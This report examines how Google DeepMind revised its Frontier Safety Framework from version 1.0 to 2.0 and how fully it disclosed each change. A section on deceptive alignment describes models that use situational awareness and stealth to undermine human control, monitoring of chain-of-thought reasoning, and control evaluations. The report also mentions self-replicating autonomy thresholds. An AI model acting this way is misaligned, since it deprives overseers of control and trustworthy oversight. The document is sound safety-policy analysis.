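# How Google DeepMind announced and justified changes to its Frontier Safety Framework

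## The 2024 framework and what it said about future revisions

The Frontier Safety Framework is a public document from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It describes how the company tests its most capable models for the ability to cause severe harm, and what it plans to do when a model comes close to having that ability. It covers harms such as a biological attack or the disruption of critical infrastructure, while other Google policies deal with more ordinary failings of AI products. The company published version 1.0 on 17 May 2024 and has since revised the framework three times, in February 2025 (version 2.0), September 2025 (version 3.0) and April 2026 (version 3.1).

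Documents of this kind go back to 2023, when METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, was advising developers on what it called responsible scaling policies. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes such a policy as stating what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and at what point going further would be too dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI each published one that year. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's analysis of the latest version, counts Google DeepMind as the third frontier AI company to do so.

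These policies were voluntary, and developers wrote their own, so they could also change them. METR addressed this in its guidance, asking developers to ensure that changes to a policy don't happen "in a rushed or opaque way". Google DeepMind linked to that guidance in the first footnote of version 1.0.

### How version 1.0 worked

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is based on Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), levels of capability at which, without protective measures, a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set a CCL, the company's researchers worked out the main ways a model could cause harm in a field, then looked for the smallest set of abilities it would need to cause harm in one of those ways. They started with seven CCLs across four fields.

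| Risk domain | CCL | What a model at this level could do |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Autonomy level 1 | Acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware |
| Biosecurity | Bio amateur enablement level 1 | Significantly help a non-expert to develop known biological threats |
| Biosecurity | Bio expert enablement level 1 | Significantly help an expert to develop new biological threats that could cause a high-severity incident |
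| Cybersecurity | Cyber autonomy level 1 | Fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security |
| Cybersecurity | Cyber enablement level 1 | Enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks |
| Machine learning R&D | Machine Learning R&D level 1 | Significantly speed up AI research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress |
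| Machine learning R&D | Machine Learning R&D level 2 | Fully automate AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour |

In all seven cases, the main concern was people misusing or mismanaging a model. The company left it to a later version to cover models that themselves act against human interests.

To detect when a model was approaching a CCL, Google DeepMind planned "early warning evaluations", tests of dangerous capabilities that a model should pass some time before it reaches the CCL. The company aimed to run them each time a model's effective compute grew sixfold, and also for every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after its main training run. Effective compute combines model size, the amount of data, improvements in algorithms and raw computing power. The company roughly estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds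 to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

The tests had to give warning at least one testing interval before a model reached a CCL. Suppose a model would reach a CCL at 36 units of effective compute. The company would design the tests to trigger a warning by 6 units at the latest, one sixfold step earlier. If it tests the model at 5 units and sees no warning, the next test comes at 30 units and triggers the warning before the model reaches 36. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind called the mark that sets off the warning an "evaluation threshold". It later used the name "alert threshold", which the glossary of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, describes as a mark set slightly earlier than the CCL itself.

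The company planned two kinds of response to a warning. One kind, security mitigations, guards against theft of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own machines and remove the developer's safeguards. Google DeepMind described five levels of security, from level 0, which is ordinary industry practice, to level 4, at which even its own staff generally have no access to the weights. The American research organisation RAND (2024) grades such security on a five-step scale, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Google DeepMind matched its levels only approximately to an interim version of that scale, with its level 1 near RAND's third step and its level 4 near the fifth.

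Version 1.0 set out four levels of deployment mitigations, which limit what users can get out of a model once it is in service. Level 0 was general safety training and filtering. At level 1, the company would aim safeguards at the specific dangerous capability and periodically test them by attacking them. Level 2 added a safety case, which the version 3.1 glossary defines as an assessable argument that a model's severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. Version 1.0 used the term only at this level. The company would use a safety case to decide how robust the safeguards had to be, and would deploy the model only after showing that they were that robust. Level 3 meant high confidence that nobody could access the capability, and the company called the technical means of achieving this an open research problem.

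If a model crossed the threshold before the right protections were ready, the company "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. This was meant to prevent any model from reaching a CCL without adequate security, or being deployed at a CCL without adequate safeguards. The commitment is probably the firmest in the document, but the second "or" allows the company to continue if it adds protocols.

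Version 1.0 also did not state which security level or deployment level went with each CCL. (The shared numbering is misleading, because a "level 1" CCL has nothing to do with level 1 security.) For example, a model able to help an amateur build a biological weapon would trigger a response plan, but the framework did not describe what the plan would contain. Google DeepMind listed the matching of CCLs to protections as future work.

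### What Google DeepMind said about changing it

Google DeepMind called version 1.0 of the Framework "exploratory and based on preliminary research", planned to review it periodically, and aimed to have it in operation by early 2025. It expected the Framework to "evolve substantially" as its understanding of the risks and benefits improved, and said it would "publish substantive revisions as appropriate". Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) gave slightly different reasons for change in the launch post, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, where they expected the Framework to evolve "as we learn from its implementation", as understanding of the risks improved, and through work with industry, academia and government.

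Google DeepMind warned that the framework would change but said very little about how it would revise it. It committed only to publishing substantive revisions as appropriate, which leaves the company to decide which revisions are substantive and when publication is appropriate. It did not promise, in either the framework or the post, to list the changes in a new version or give reasons for them. It also did not name anyone who would have to approve a revision.

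METR's earlier guidance lists five components of a good policy, and the fifth, accountability, covers how the policy itself changes. Google DeepMind's summary of responsible scaling in version 1.0 has four components: identifying dangerous levels of capability, detecting them, preparing protections, and involving outsiders "where appropriate". The summary doesn't include managing changes to the policy, although the company thanked METR for its expertise in the acknowledgements.

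The company said more about what it planned to work on. It wanted more precise risk models and better techniques for eliciting a model's capabilities, so that it would not underestimate them. It named misaligned AI and chemical, radiological and nuclear risks as possible additions, along with higher CCLs in the existing domains. It was also exploring when to alert outside bodies that a model had crossed a threshold, and how to involve independent third parties in its assessments.

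Almost every specific item on that list is an addition. The company also wrote that it expected the CCLs to "evolve" and that it would be "refining" the set, and either word could cover removing a threshold or weakening a definition. But a reader in May 2024 would have expected the document to become longer and stricter, with more kinds of risk and fewer details left unspecified.

### Plans without commitments

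The day after publication, Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety policies, posted a line-by-line critique titled *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* (Stein-Perlman, 2024). Stein-Perlman approved of some parts, including the choice of risk domains and the details about testing, but mainly objected that the document contained plans and no commitments. Google DeepMind often used the word "aim", including for its testing schedule, and never used "commit". Stein-Perlman also argued that because the protections had no fixed link to test results, the text was too imprecise for anyone to commit to. The company hadn't said how it would amend the document, which Stein-Perlman found unsurprising because there were no formal commitments to amend.

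Google DeepMind's staff did not dispute the main point. One of them replied under Stein-Perlman's post that the company would "prefer to try it out for a while and iron out any issues", because the science was young, and that it was already running dangerous-capability tests without a formal commitment to do so. Three months later, in August 2024, three of the people behind the Framework responded to the criticism in a summary of their team's work, *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024). They agreed that commentators had "accurately" found no commitments in the Framework. They wrote that they ultimately cared about whether the work gets done, and pointed to the tests they had run and reported for Gemini 1.5.

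Some readers thought this promise was too easy to keep. A commenter under the LessWrong copy of that summary called the text "a baseline of zero" because a promise to come up with some plan after a warning rules out almost nothing. The commenter also asked what would have to happen before commitments became reasonable. Mowshowitz was milder in *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), a few weeks after the launch. He wrote that any framework, even an incomplete and unambitious one, is far better than none.

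Both sides have a point, but they agree that version 1.0 contained no commitments, which matters when comparing versions. If so, a later version could drop something from it without breaking a promise. For example, the company could have doubled the sixfold testing interval a year later without going back on its word, because it had only been "aiming" for six.

It would still have been a retreat in a weaker sense. People outside the company had only the published text to work out how early Google DeepMind would notice a dangerous model, and after such an edit they would have expected it to notice one later than before. This weaker sense fits the Framework, so a revision counts as a retreat where the new text sets a lower standard for the company than the old text did, whether or not the old text was binding.

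The lack of commitments also makes explanations more valuable. Readers can see what is gone when a company drops a firm promise, but when it rewords an aim, they can't tell whether it has changed its mind or only tidied a sentence unless it tells them. The exchange under Stein-Perlman's post shows how easily wording can leave outsiders unsure. Stein-Perlman couldn't work out whether "deployment" included Google's internal use of a model, or whether testing would continue after a model's release. The staff member clarified in the post's comment thread that "deployment" meant external deployment unless otherwise stated, and that the three-month testing rule was supposed to cover models already in service, which was "just poor wording on our part".

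### Sorting the changes

A company can tell readers about a revision through a version history, a changelog or a redline. A version history lists past versions with their dates and usually links. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page has one, with four version numbers and dates. It shows that revisions took place, but readers must compare two documents to find out what changed. A changelog lists the changes between two versions, with or without reasons. It saves readers that work, but the company chooses which changes to include. A redline marks every deletion and insertion in the new text against the old one, but it gives no reasons and makes punctuation changes as prominent as deleted safeguards. The fullest account would combine a redline with a changelog that gives reasons.

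This report classifies each change by whether Google DeepMind disclosed it and gave a reason. A change is explained if the company stated it and gave a reason, whether in a blog post, in the Overview that opens the document, in a footnote or in a list of versions. It is announced if the company stated it but gave no reason, and silent if a reader can find it only by comparing the two texts. A general remark that a new version reflects what the company has learned doesn't explain any particular edit. Calling a change silent implies nothing about the motive, since the change may be trivial or an improvement that nobody thought to mention.

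A change tightens the Framework if it requires more of the company, such as testing more models or providing stronger protection at the same CCL, and loosens it if it requires less. Compared with testing at every sixfold increase in effective compute, testing at every fourfold increase would be tighter and testing at every tenfold increase would be looser. Many edits are harder to classify. If a later version had "external deployment" where version 1.0 has "deployment", the wording would look narrower, but by the staff member's account it would only record what the company had meant all along. The direction of such a change is unclear, so it would be unfair to call it a loosening.

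Treating disclosure and direction separately allows a comparison of how fully the company explained changes that loosened the framework and changes that tightened it. Counts of explained, announced and silent changes can illustrate a pattern but don't measure one, partly because they depend on how the edits are divided. If a revision renames the biosecurity domain, merges its two CCLs and rewrites the rationale for each, that could be one change, or three, or four, and somebody who wanted a high number of silent changes could get it by dividing the edits finely. The edits also differ greatly in importance, so one deleted safeguard may matter more than a dozen rewordings.

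## February 2025: the changes Google DeepMind announced and the reasons it gave

On 4 February 2025, less than nine months after version 1.0, Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of the Framework with a blog post about it. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) lists three "key updates". The company now recommended a level of security for each CCL, it had one procedure for safeguards on models that people could misuse, and it had added a section on deceptive alignment, its term for the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. It wrote that the key updates "include" these, so it wasn't claiming to give a full list. (It had also removed the autonomy domain, for example, which it mentioned only in a footnote to the new document.)

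Google DeepMind gave a reason for each of the three changes. But it mostly explained what it added, and said less about what the first two additions replaced.

### The week before Paris

On 21 May 2024, four days after version 1.0 came out, Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists "Google / Google DeepMind" among the sixteen signatories. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Version 2.0 appeared the week before that summit, according to Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025).

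Google DeepMind already had a framework, so it arguably didn't need a new one to meet the deadline. But the signatories had also promised to set out how they would choose and apply protections once a model became dangerous, and version 1.0 had put off matching protections to CCLs. The first two updates partly filled that gap. In its post, the company called the Seoul commitments an important step but didn't present them as a reason for the revision.

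The commitments also covered revisions. In AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promise that if their approaches evolve they will "provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates". Google DeepMind had not promised explanations in version 1.0, but it did so within a week of publishing it. The promise was voluntary and did not specify how detailed the reasons had to be or whether every edit needed one. Readers can still judge the February post by this standard, which the company had accepted.

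Google's *Responsible AI*, posted the same day, covers the new Framework in a few lines. It also presents the company's annual report on responsible AI and a revision of its AI Principles, the general rules it first published in 2018. Google justified the revision by citing the spread of AI, the global competition for leadership in it, and its belief that democracies should lead. It listed three new "core tenets" but did not mention that the old Principles had ruled out building AI for weapons or surveillance. Reporters, such as those at SiliconANGLE (2025), pointed out that this section was gone. Google DeepMind wrote that the Principles would guide its future work on the Framework.

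### A security level for each CCL

In the post's subtitle, Google DeepMind promised "stronger security protocols on the path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most intellectual work). Version 2.0 has five misuse CCLs, and for each one the company recommended a minimum level of protection against theft on RAND's scale. The last column of the table below follows the short definitions in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies.

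| CCL in version 2.0 | What a model at this level could do | Recommended level | Whom the level should stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift 1 | Greatly help a poorly resourced attacker to cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear means | SL2 | Most professional but opportunistic attackers |
| Cyber autonomy level 1 | Drastically cut the cost of attacks on weakly defended organisations | SL2 | As above |
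| Cyber uplift level 1 | Cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more | SL2 | As above |
| Machine Learning R&D uplift level 1 | Substantially speed up AI progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| Machine Learning R&D autonomy level 1 | Fully automate AI research at a competitive cost | SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |

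In the post, Google DeepMind explained only the two highest recommendations. It said that a model that speeds up AI research could help whoever steals it build more dangerous models, and that society would have less chance to adapt if such models spread without control. In the Framework, it explained every recommendation. For the two cyber CCLs, it argued that defences may improve along with attacks, so the harm from a theft is uncertain and doesn't clearly justify security that slows innovation. For the CBRN level, it argued that poorly resourced attackers are unlikely to be able to steal the weights.

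The CBRN argument is the weakest of these, because the thief and the attacker don't have to be the same person. A capable criminal group could steal the model and leak it for anyone to use. Google DeepMind said in the same table cell that leaks could be "highly damaging", but it set the security level by what the eventual user could steal.

The new levels replaced Google DeepMind's own five levels from version 1.0, each of which came with concrete measures. At level 1, the company would secure model storage and keep models in development separate from those in service. At level 3, developers could access the weights only from hardened, tamper-resistant workstations with extra logging. Level 4 required special chips that protect data while processing it. Version 2.0 includes none of these measures. Google DeepMind wrote in the new version that it was citing RAND's levels only for their principles,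 not for the "benchmarks", RAND's lists of concrete measures. Its reason was that AI security is an active research area and the right measures will change. It also quoted RAND's warning that the benchmarks are not a complete standard.

This is a decent reason for not treating RAND's lists as a checklist. The company explained its recommendations for each CCL, but not why it dropped its own list of measures, which it could have kept as examples. In the post it said only that it had drawn on "wider research to evolve" the levels. With the old list, someone outside the company could ask whether it had moved its developers to hardened workstations. It is much harder to ask whether its controls are "generally aligned" with a principle.

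It's also doubtful that the new protocols were "stronger". Level 1 in the old table was already close to RAND's security level 3, and the table's top level was close to RAND's level 5. Version 2.0 assigns only level 2 to three of its five CCLs, and level 5 to none. The comparison is rough, and no CCL lost promised protection, because version 1.0 hadn't committed to a particular level for any of them. But "more specific" would have been a safer description, except perhaps for the two machine learning CCLs.

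### The collective-action argument

Google DeepMind presented these levels as recommendations for the whole field. It justified this by arguing that security is a collective-action problem, because one developer's effort is worth much less to society if the others don't make it too. Suppose five developers each have a model that can automate AI research. If four adopt SL4, which slows down their own researchers, and the fifth stays at SL2, a thief will target the fifth, and the capability will get out despite the other four's precautions. The company therefore urged all developers to strengthen security together and agree on common standards.

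The argument works well when several developers have equally capable models, but less well for the first to reach that level of capability. Until others catch up, such a model can't be stolen from anyone else, so the leader's security provides nearly its full benefit. Google DeepMind is one of the few companies that could plausibly be the leader. By the company's own reasoning, a delay of even a few months would also help, because it worried that society would have too little time to adapt to these models.

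In the post, Google DeepMind used this argument only to conclude that all developers should do more. On the opening page of version 2.0, it also came close to concluding that no developer should have to go first, writing that its own adoption of the protocols "may depend" on whether other developers adopt similar ones. The post did not mention this possible condition.

Other developers had started to address the security of model weights. METR compared twelve policies in March 2025 and found provisions for securing weights in eleven, though these varied a lot in strength. Anthropic planned to be highly protected against most attackers, including organised criminals and its own employees, once a model needed its next security standard. At its strictest level, Meta promised protection against hacking only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable.

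### One procedure for every misuse CCL

The second update is a new procedure for safeguards on deployed models. Google DeepMind called it "more consistent" in its list of key updates and "more rigorous" further down. Staff develop and test safeguards against a dangerous capability while writing a safety case. A corporate governance body then reviews the safety case, and the company makes the model generally available only if that body approves. After the release, the company keeps reviewing the safeguards and the safety case. It said it made the change because "all critical capabilities warrant this thorough mitigation process".

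Google DeepMind explained the new procedure's origin only in footnote 6 of version 2.0, where it wrote that the procedure derives from Deployment Level 2 in version 1.0. It said it had extended the process because it was worth applying to every CCL and because it "extends naturally" to risks that had called for Deployment Level 3. This is one of the few places in the revision where the company named an old provision, said what had become of it and explained why.

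The table sets the new procedure beside the three old levels above general safety training.

| | Condition for deployment | Use inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0, Level 1 | Standard industry safeguards against the specific capability, where appropriate, with periodic test attacks | No provision |
| Version 1.0, Level 2 | Safeguards that demonstrably meet a robustness target | Some protection, such as automated monitoring and logging of large internal deployments |
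| Version 1.0, Level 3 | High confidence that nobody can access the capability | Highly restricted and monitored |
| Version 2.0, every misuse CCL | A governance body finds the safety case adequate | No provision in this procedure |

The new procedure is clearly tighter than Level 1, so "more rigorous" is a fair description here. Version 2.0 no longer allowed the company to decide that even a model able to help amateurs build biological weapons needed only Level 1, with no safety case.

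The new procedure looks weaker when compared with Level 2, where the target, as Google DeepMind described it, was to keep the number of incidents below "a prespecified amount". For example, if the company decided in advance that testers could break the safeguards in at most two of every thousand attempts, and they succeeded in ten, it would have to delay the model under Level 2. Under the new procedure, it can report the ten in its safety case and argue that the likely harm is still small, and the governance body decides whether this is good enough. The body may well be strict, but it decides after seeing the result, probably with a launch date in mind. A target fixed beforehand is meant to prevent the temptation to relax the standard at that point.

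Google DeepMind didn't mention in footnote 6 that it had dropped the target, and it didn't give the following reasons, by which the change could be defended. It's hard to say in advance how many incidents of misuse are tolerable, and a number might suggest more precision than anyone has. The company could also still set a target within a particular safety case.

It didn't mention the internal safeguards either. Under the new procedure, a model needs an approved safety case only before "general availability", which Google DeepMind defined as public release for production use without significant restrictions. A model available only to Google's staff or a small group of outside testers doesn't need one. This gap matters most for the machine learning CCLs, because a model that automates AI research would do much of its most consequential work inside the laboratory that built it, perhaps long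 before any release. The company seems to have seen part of the problem, because it wrote under future work that these models may need measures "beyond security and deployment mitigations".

The claim about Level 3, that the new procedure "extends naturally," is logically plausible. A safety case has to consider how likely and how harmful misuse would be, so for a dangerous enough capability, the only adequate case might be one showing that nobody can access it. The new procedure could then produce the same result as the old level, but it doesn't have to. Under version 1.0, a model that needed Level 3 would have had to stay undeployed until somebody found a reliable way to prevent access. Under version 2.0, the same model can be deployed if the governance body accepts a weaker argument. Version 2.0 therefore dropped the written idea that some capabilities call for complete prevention. No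 CCL lost a Level 3 requirement, because none had one, and the company had called all these options illustrative.

The changes raised the minimum but left the most demanding standards in the old table to internal judgement, so "more consistent" describes them better than "more rigorous".

### An "industry leading" approach to deceptive alignment

The third update comes closest to purely adding to the framework. Google DeepMind presented the new section as building on the first version's work on misuse. It defines deceptive alignment more broadly than usual, as any deliberate undermining of human control, whether or not the model pretends to share its developers' aims. METR uses the term for a model that appears to share those aims while its developers are watching but secretly pursues its own.

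Google DeepMind set two CCLs for this risk, based on instrumental reasoning, the ability to work out the steps towards a goal. A model reaches level 1 if it has enough situational awareness and stealth that, without further protection, the company can't rule out that it will significantly undermine human control. Situational awareness means working out and using relevant facts about where and how the model is running, and stealth means getting around basic oversight. The protection at level 1 is an automated monitor that checks the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for signs of such scheming. A model reaches level 2 when the company can't detect or rule out the danger even with monitoring. The company listed the protections for level 2 as "Future work".

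The company also described how developers could argue that a model is safe. They could show that it lacks the abilities in level 1 or, if it has them, use "control evaluations" to show that the monitor would catch it. In these evaluations, testers check whether the safeguards hold up against a model that is trying to get past them. The company wrote that "AI developers should" do these things, whereas in the misuse section it had said what it would do itself.

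In the post, the company twice called this approach "industry leading". It also said that it didn't expect monitoring to remain sufficient if models became better at instrumental reasoning, and that it didn't know how likely this was. The Framework described the section as "exploratory" and the approach as "one possible approach". The list of key updates included the "industry leading" claim but not these caveats. The claim is compatible with the caveats if it means only that other companies had done less, and in that sense it is fairly well supported. A month later, METR listed deceptive alignment as a covered threat for only one of the twelve companies, Google DeepMind. Naver and xAI covered loss of control, a related risk, and xAI said that its plans for it were not fully developed. But companies had only begun to work on the problem, so being ahead of the others is weak evidence that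 the approach would work.

The company did start testing for these abilities. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on a later family of models, records that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of five stealth challenges and two of eleven situational awareness challenges, and that it had not reached a CCL. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined the company's argument that its models couldn't yet scheme against their developers. The reviewers could not tell from the published documents whether this safety case had influenced the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 or was only a piece of research. Calling the section exploratory predictably left outsiders unable to tell how much it affected the company's decisions.

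### What reporters heard

Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's general counsel and head of governance, gave Semafor a reason that isn't in the post. He said the company's tests and safeguards had to evolve because of models that become more capable by doing more computation while they answer, and AI agents that use tools and take on more tasks by themselves. This reason is more concrete than most of those in the post. It would also fit an edit the company hadn't announced, the removal of the rule tying tests to every sixfold increase in effective compute, although Lue didn't make that connection in the article.

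Helen King, the senior director of responsibility, saw an advantage in the new reasoning models and compared them to pupils who have to explain their thinking in an exam. Her comparison helps to explain why the company chose to monitor the chain of thought, but the post again includes no such explanation. Semafor's reporter wrote that deceptive models were "nothing to lose sleep over".

The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's new AI safety guidelines aim to stop systems from outsmarting* also led with deceptive alignment, but it did report that the company had no solution yet for level 2. It also reported that "these safety measures" had already been part of the development of Gemini 2.0. That went further than the post, which said that the company had applied the Framework to Gemini 2.0, when version 1.0 was the only one published. Both outlets covered the additions Google DeepMind listed, and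 neither reported that anything had been removed.

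## Changes in version 2.0 that the February post left out

Version 2.0 has many changes from version 1.0 that Google DeepMind did not list among its key updates. The table shows the most important ones. It leaves out the old security and deployment levels because the company announced what replaced them. In the table, "General remark" refers to a line under future work where Google DeepMind wrote that it had "updated our CCLs and underlying threat models", without naming any CCL or describing a change.

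| Version 2.0 compared with version 1.0 | Direction | Where mentioned | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomy domain | Looser for misuse | Footnote 9 | Yes |
| Tests "regularly", in place of every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning | Looser | Nowhere | None |
| No statement that a model's capabilities include whatever foreseeable fine-tuning could add | Probably looser | Nowhere | None |
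| A response plan that "may involve" a hold, in place of "would put on hold" | Looser | Nowhere | None |
| One CBRN level, in place of two biosecurity levels | Unclear | General remark | None |
| A cyber level based on a tenfold cut in costs, in place of one based on what an amateur can do | Unclear | General remark | None |
| AI progress at twice its 2020–2024 rate, in place of algorithmic progress at three times its pace | Unclear | General remark | None |
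| Full automation of AI research at a competitive cost, in place of a fraction of the cost of human labour | Tighter | General remark | None |
| No plan to forecast when models will reach CCLs | Looser | Nowhere | None |
| Named councils to review response plans and the use of the Framework | Tighter | In the new text, but not as a change | None |
| Adoption that may depend on other developers | Looser | In the Overview, but not as a change | Yes |

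Two of these changes make the Framework stricter, so the post left out even some changes that would have reflected well on the company. Companies seem to leave out many changes, whether they strengthen or weaken a commitment. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced individual commitments through eight revisions of several companies' frameworks. Someone who read only the company's own account would have missed the change, or its direction, for 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one. Zhu did not trace the revision from 1.0 to 2.0, and checked the coding with AI models rather than a second human coder.

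### The footnote on autonomy

Google DeepMind explained the removal of the autonomy domain better than any other change in the table. The domain's only CCL was for a model that can acquire the resources to run copies of itself. In footnote 9, the company wrote that it had removed the domain because its section on misalignment now covered most of the advanced risk. It added that its threat models for misuse suggested such a model would need no heightened deployment safeguards, and that RAND's security level 2 would be enough to protect the model's weights.

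The point about misalignment is only partly right, because the new deceptive alignment CCLs measure a different ability, namely how well a model understands its situation and evades oversight. If a criminal stole a model and it followed instructions to earn money by fraud, rent servers and copy itself onto them, it would cross the old threshold without deceiving the person in charge of it. The new protection is a monitor that checks the model's written reasoning, and a thief would be unlikely to turn it on. Version 1.0 covered this kind of case, since it defined the whole domain as misuse. But the new CCLs may well give earlier warning of danger from the model itself, because a model could learn to evade oversight before it could pay for its own servers.

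The point about misuse is harder to judge because the company didn't publish the threat models. Less than nine months earlier, Google DeepMind had written that misuse of such a model could pose "difficult-to-predict and large-magnitude risks". In the footnote it reached roughly the opposite conclusion without explaining why. It didn't argue, as it reasonably could have, that a self-copying model would do severe harm mainly by some specific means, such as a wave of cyberattacks, and that the cyber CCLs already cover this.

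It's also unclear why the company deleted the autonomy CCL after working out a security level for it, the same level it recommended for three of the five misuse CCLs it kept. The reason may be the new deployment procedure. Version 2.0 calls for an approved safety case for every misuse CCL, and the company had apparently decided that autonomy didn't need one. The company said it adopted the procedure because all critical capabilities warrant it. Removing autonomy from the list made that reason easier to give, since the company's own analysis had found that autonomy didn't warrant the procedure.

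Without the CCL, the Framework also no longer called for early warning tests of this ability. Zvi Mowshowitz, who compared the two versions in the week of the release, would have kept the tests even if they led to no special protections. That seems right, since the results are useful to people outside the company whatever it decides to do about them.

The February post doesn't mention autonomy. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), a plain-text copy in an archive of AI policy documents, omits the footnotes and the introductory page. AGORA marks the omissions and links to the original, but anyone who reads only that copy will not learn that the company removed the autonomy domain, or that its adoption of the Framework may depend on its competitors.

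### A testing schedule without numbers

Version 1.0 aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Version 2.0 replaced these intervals with an intention to test the company's most powerful models "regularly", which sets no limit on the time between tests.

The old testing intervals also set the safety margin. Google DeepMind kept the principle that a warning should come at least one round of tests before a model reaches a CCL, but how early that is depends on the gap between rounds. If a model would reach a CCL at 36 units of effective compute, testing at every sixfold increase meant the warning had to come by 6 units. Testing at every doubling would allow it to come as late as 18 units, and testing at every tenfold increase would require it by 3.6. The new text allows all of these schedules, so outsiders can no longer work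 out the margin.

The company may have had good reasons for dropping both rules, but Tom Lue's point about models that compute for longer while they answer would explain only the loss of the compute rule. The three-month rule was tied to the calendar and would have caught improvements that the compute rule missed.

Version 2.0 improved the testing plans in some ways. Google DeepMind now also intended to test any model that might show an exceptional jump in ability, and said it might test more often if progress made the safety margin too thin. It could have combined this flexibility with a fixed schedule, for example by promising to test at least every six months and more often when needed.

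Stein-Perlman, who had criticised version 1.0 for containing no commitments, found version 2.0 "not very commitment-y" and quoted the sentence with "regularly" as the first example. Mowshowitz thought that companies needed hard commitments in such places because outsiders trust them so little, though he accepted that a rigid rule will sometimes be foolish.

A smaller edit affects what the tests are supposed to measure. In a footnote to version 1.0, Google DeepMind treated anything that "reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning and scaffolding" could add as part of a model's capabilities. (Scaffolding is software that lets a model use tools or work through a task in steps.) In version 2.0, the company seeks to test models with "appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations", which may include fine-tuning but doesn't mention it. The omission matters because someone who steals a model can fine-tune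 it, and a test without fine-tuning may underestimate the capabilities of the resulting model.

### From "would" to "may"

The clause on pausing in version 1.0 already allowed the company to use additional protocols instead. In version 2.0, the response plan "may involve" a pause. The company also dropped this sentence from version 3.0.

The new wording is weaker than the change of one verb suggests, because version 2.0 also leaves out the result that the pause or the extra protocols were meant to ensure. Google DeepMind had said that no model would be at a CCL without the right security and deployment safeguards, and readers could hold the company to that result whatever means it chose.

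The part about deployment is largely preserved elsewhere, since the new procedure doesn't allow general release until a governance body has approved the safety case. Nothing replaces the part about security. If a model in training set off the warning for automated AI research while its weights were protected only at RAND's level 2, the old text required the company to keep the model from reaching the CCL until security caught up. The company can now write a response plan in which training continues and security improves a few months later. Someone could steal the weights during those months, and the review before release wouldn't undo the theft.

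The change has some merit. The company named the councils that would review and approve response plans, and it added that any pause would last until adequate protections could be applied. Neither detail was in version 1.0. However, version 1.0 already allowed for warnings to which a pause may be the wrong response, such as those from a faulty test, because the company gave more precise tests as an example of an additional protocol.

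### The redrawn thresholds

Version 2.0 replaced the amateur and expert biosecurity CCLs with a single level, CBRN uplift 1, which covers more kinds of weapon. The company had named chemical, radiological and nuclear risks as possible additions in 2024, but the February post did not mention the change.

However, the new level covers fewer kinds of attacker. A well-funded virologist who used a model to design a more dangerous pathogen would have fallen under the old expert CCL. The new level is for help to "a low-resourced actor", so it doesn't clearly cover this person. It also requires mass casualties, a higher threshold than the "severe harm" in the old amateur CCL.

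The merger also made it easier to justify RAND's level 2 for this CCL by arguing that the attackers lack the means to steal the weights. That argument wouldn't have worked for the expert CCL, because a model that reached it might attract a state weapons programme.

Version 2.0 replaced the cyber CCL for amateurs with one that covers any attacker and is reached when a model cuts the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. Mowshowitz worried that the new CBRN and cyber thresholds were substantially higher than the old ones, and asked what the company was measuring the reduction against. Google DeepMind had already answered this in footnote 13, where it fixed the cyber comparison at 2024 AI technology, so reductions from successive models add up. If each model were instead compared with the best one already available, eleven models in a row could each cut costs by a fifth, bringing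 them below a tenth of where they started, without any of them reaching the threshold. For CBRN, the company compared the model with using no generative AI.

The first machine learning CCL changed from "improving the pace of algorithmic progress by 3X" to AI progress at about twice its 2020–2024 rate. The lower multiple doesn't necessarily make the threshold stricter, because algorithmic progress is only one part of AI progress, which also comes from more computing power. Suppose that each contributes half, and that a model triples algorithmic progress without affecting growth in computing power. Overall progress then doubles, since the average of three and one is two, and the old and new thresholds are the same. If algorithms contribute only a third, tripling algorithmic progress makes overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, so the model would cross the old threshold but not the new one.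 If they contribute two thirds, overall progress is about 2.3 times as fast, and the new threshold is stricter.

The old CCL also referred to research at a leading laboratory, while the new one refers to AI progress without specifying whose. A model that one company keeps to itself could transform that company's research but have much less effect on the whole field. Mowshowitz liked the change because overall progress is closer to what people worry about. That is a good reason, and the company could have stated it briefly.

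The CCL for full automation became stricter, because a model can now reach it at a higher cost. The old definition required a model to do all the work of AI research for "a fraction" of what human researchers cost, and the new one requires it to do so "at a competitive cost". A model that did the work for 90% of the human cost would meet only the new definition.

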